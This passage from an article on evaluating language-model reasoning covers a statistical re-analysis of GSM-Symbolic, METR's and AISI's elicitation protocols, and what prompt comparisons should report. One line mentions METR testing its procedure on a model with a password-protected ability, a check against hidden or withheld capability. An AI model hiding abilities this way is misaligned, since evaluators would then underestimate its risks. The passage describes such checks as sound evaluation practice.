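Such sensitivity complicates broad claims about reasoning, as a dispute over grade-school mathematics shows. To build GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) wrote 50 variants of each of 100 GSM8K problems, changing the names and numbers. Scores fell on the variants, which they took as a sign that the models don't really reason. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test on 20 of the original 25 models, all open and under 30 billion parameters.

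Their analysis accounts for 50 variants of one problem not being 50 independent problems. With that correction, only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. They also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals. When they accounted for this too, four of the eight changes were no longer significant, which suggests that harder arithmetic was part of the cause.

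Długosz and colleagues then gave the eight models four other prompts. In two, they reworded the worked solutions, once putting the given quantities and the goal under separate headings. In the other two, they asked for a Python function. For five models, the difference between originals and variants was no longer significant with any of the four prompts. Microsoft's phi-2 still did worse on the variants with both reworded prompts but not with code, which again suggests that arithmetic was the problem.

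This weakens the original claim but doesn't establish the opposite. A difference that isn't significant may still be real, particularly with only 100 original problems. A smaller difference also doesn't always mean better reasoning. With the reworded prompts, for example, Llama 3 8B lost much of its accuracy on both sets and often gave empty answers. These are also small, older models, so the results provide little evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

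### Protocols for elicitation

Organisations that test models for dangerous abilities have turned the elicitation reading into procedures. METR's version has evaluators improve the set-up on a development set of tasks before measuring the score on a separate test set. They sort the failures into three kinds:

| Failure | Example | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model ignores a simple format, or a wrong token limit stops it | Fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
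| Real | The model loses information from earlier in its context | Leave it as a failure |
| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the development set and count what remains |

Under METR's rules, an unreadable regular expression and a Hanoi answer that stops early to save space are spurious failures, while losing track of the disks is a real one. At the end, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. Ideally, another team later tries to improve it. METR also suggests testing the procedure itself on a model with a password-protected ability.

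METR describes its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet run a full evaluation with them. They deliberately favour high scores to avoid underestimating a risk. They would be unsuitable for comparing CoT with ToT, because the result would depend on which method's failures the evaluators chose to repair.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own protocol, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, in July 2025. According to the protocol, AISI's researchers set a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study and report both negative and positive results. They also consider what people with different skills, expertise and computing power could get from a model. In terms of the earlier definition, each kind of user has a different class S and a different budget B.

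Whether to use the same prompt for every model depends on what evaluators want to learn, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network, whose members include the UK, the US, Japan and the EU, advises evaluators always to score outputs in the same way. To learn how a given prompt performs, they should also keep the prompt and settings fixed. To learn the most a model can do, they may adapt the prompt to each model, but should record every change, the reason for it and its effect. The network warns that attempts to draw out a model's full ability can overfit as well as fall short.

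Adapting prompts introduces a new unfairness if one method gets more tuning than another. A ToT program tuned for a month will probably beat a CoT prompt written in five minutes, whether or not tree search helps. Equal tuning effort is hard to measure, but experimenters can at least report how many versions of each they tried. They can also commit to their plan in advance. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for registering AI evaluations before they begin.

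### What a comparison should report

For exact symbolic tasks, readers need at least the following to interpret a difference between two prompting methods:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The full text, including system instructions, worked examples and any permission to give up |
| Reasoning settings | The exact model version, the effort level and the number of reasoning tokens used |
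| Token limits | The limit and how many responses reached it |
| Attempts | Runs per problem, retries, and the treatment of errors and timeouts |
| Combination rule | Whether the score is an average, a majority vote or best of k, and who or what picks the answer |
| Cost | Input and output tokens, model calls and time per problem, including failed attempts |
| Uncertainty | The number of problems, an interval, and the results problem by problem |

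The rule for combining chains can change whether the result counts as a success. For example, the seven Game of 24 chains failed under a majority vote but succeeded under best of k.

Results for each problem matter because they allow a paired comparison. Suppose one prompt solves 60 of 100 problems and another solves 52. If we treat the scores as separate samples, they differ by only about 1.1 standard errors. But suppose 50 of the problems were solved by both prompts, so that the first alone solved 10 and the second alone solved 2. If the prompts were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time.

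The regular-expression study meets much of this standard. It reports the prompts, the token limit, the number of runs and the retry budget, and it plots success against total tokens. However, its tables have no intervals, and it reports an effort level for GPT-5.4 but not for GPT-OSS-120B, the main model. Changing the effort level alone raised GPT-5.4's score at depth 2 from 14.3% to 71.4%.
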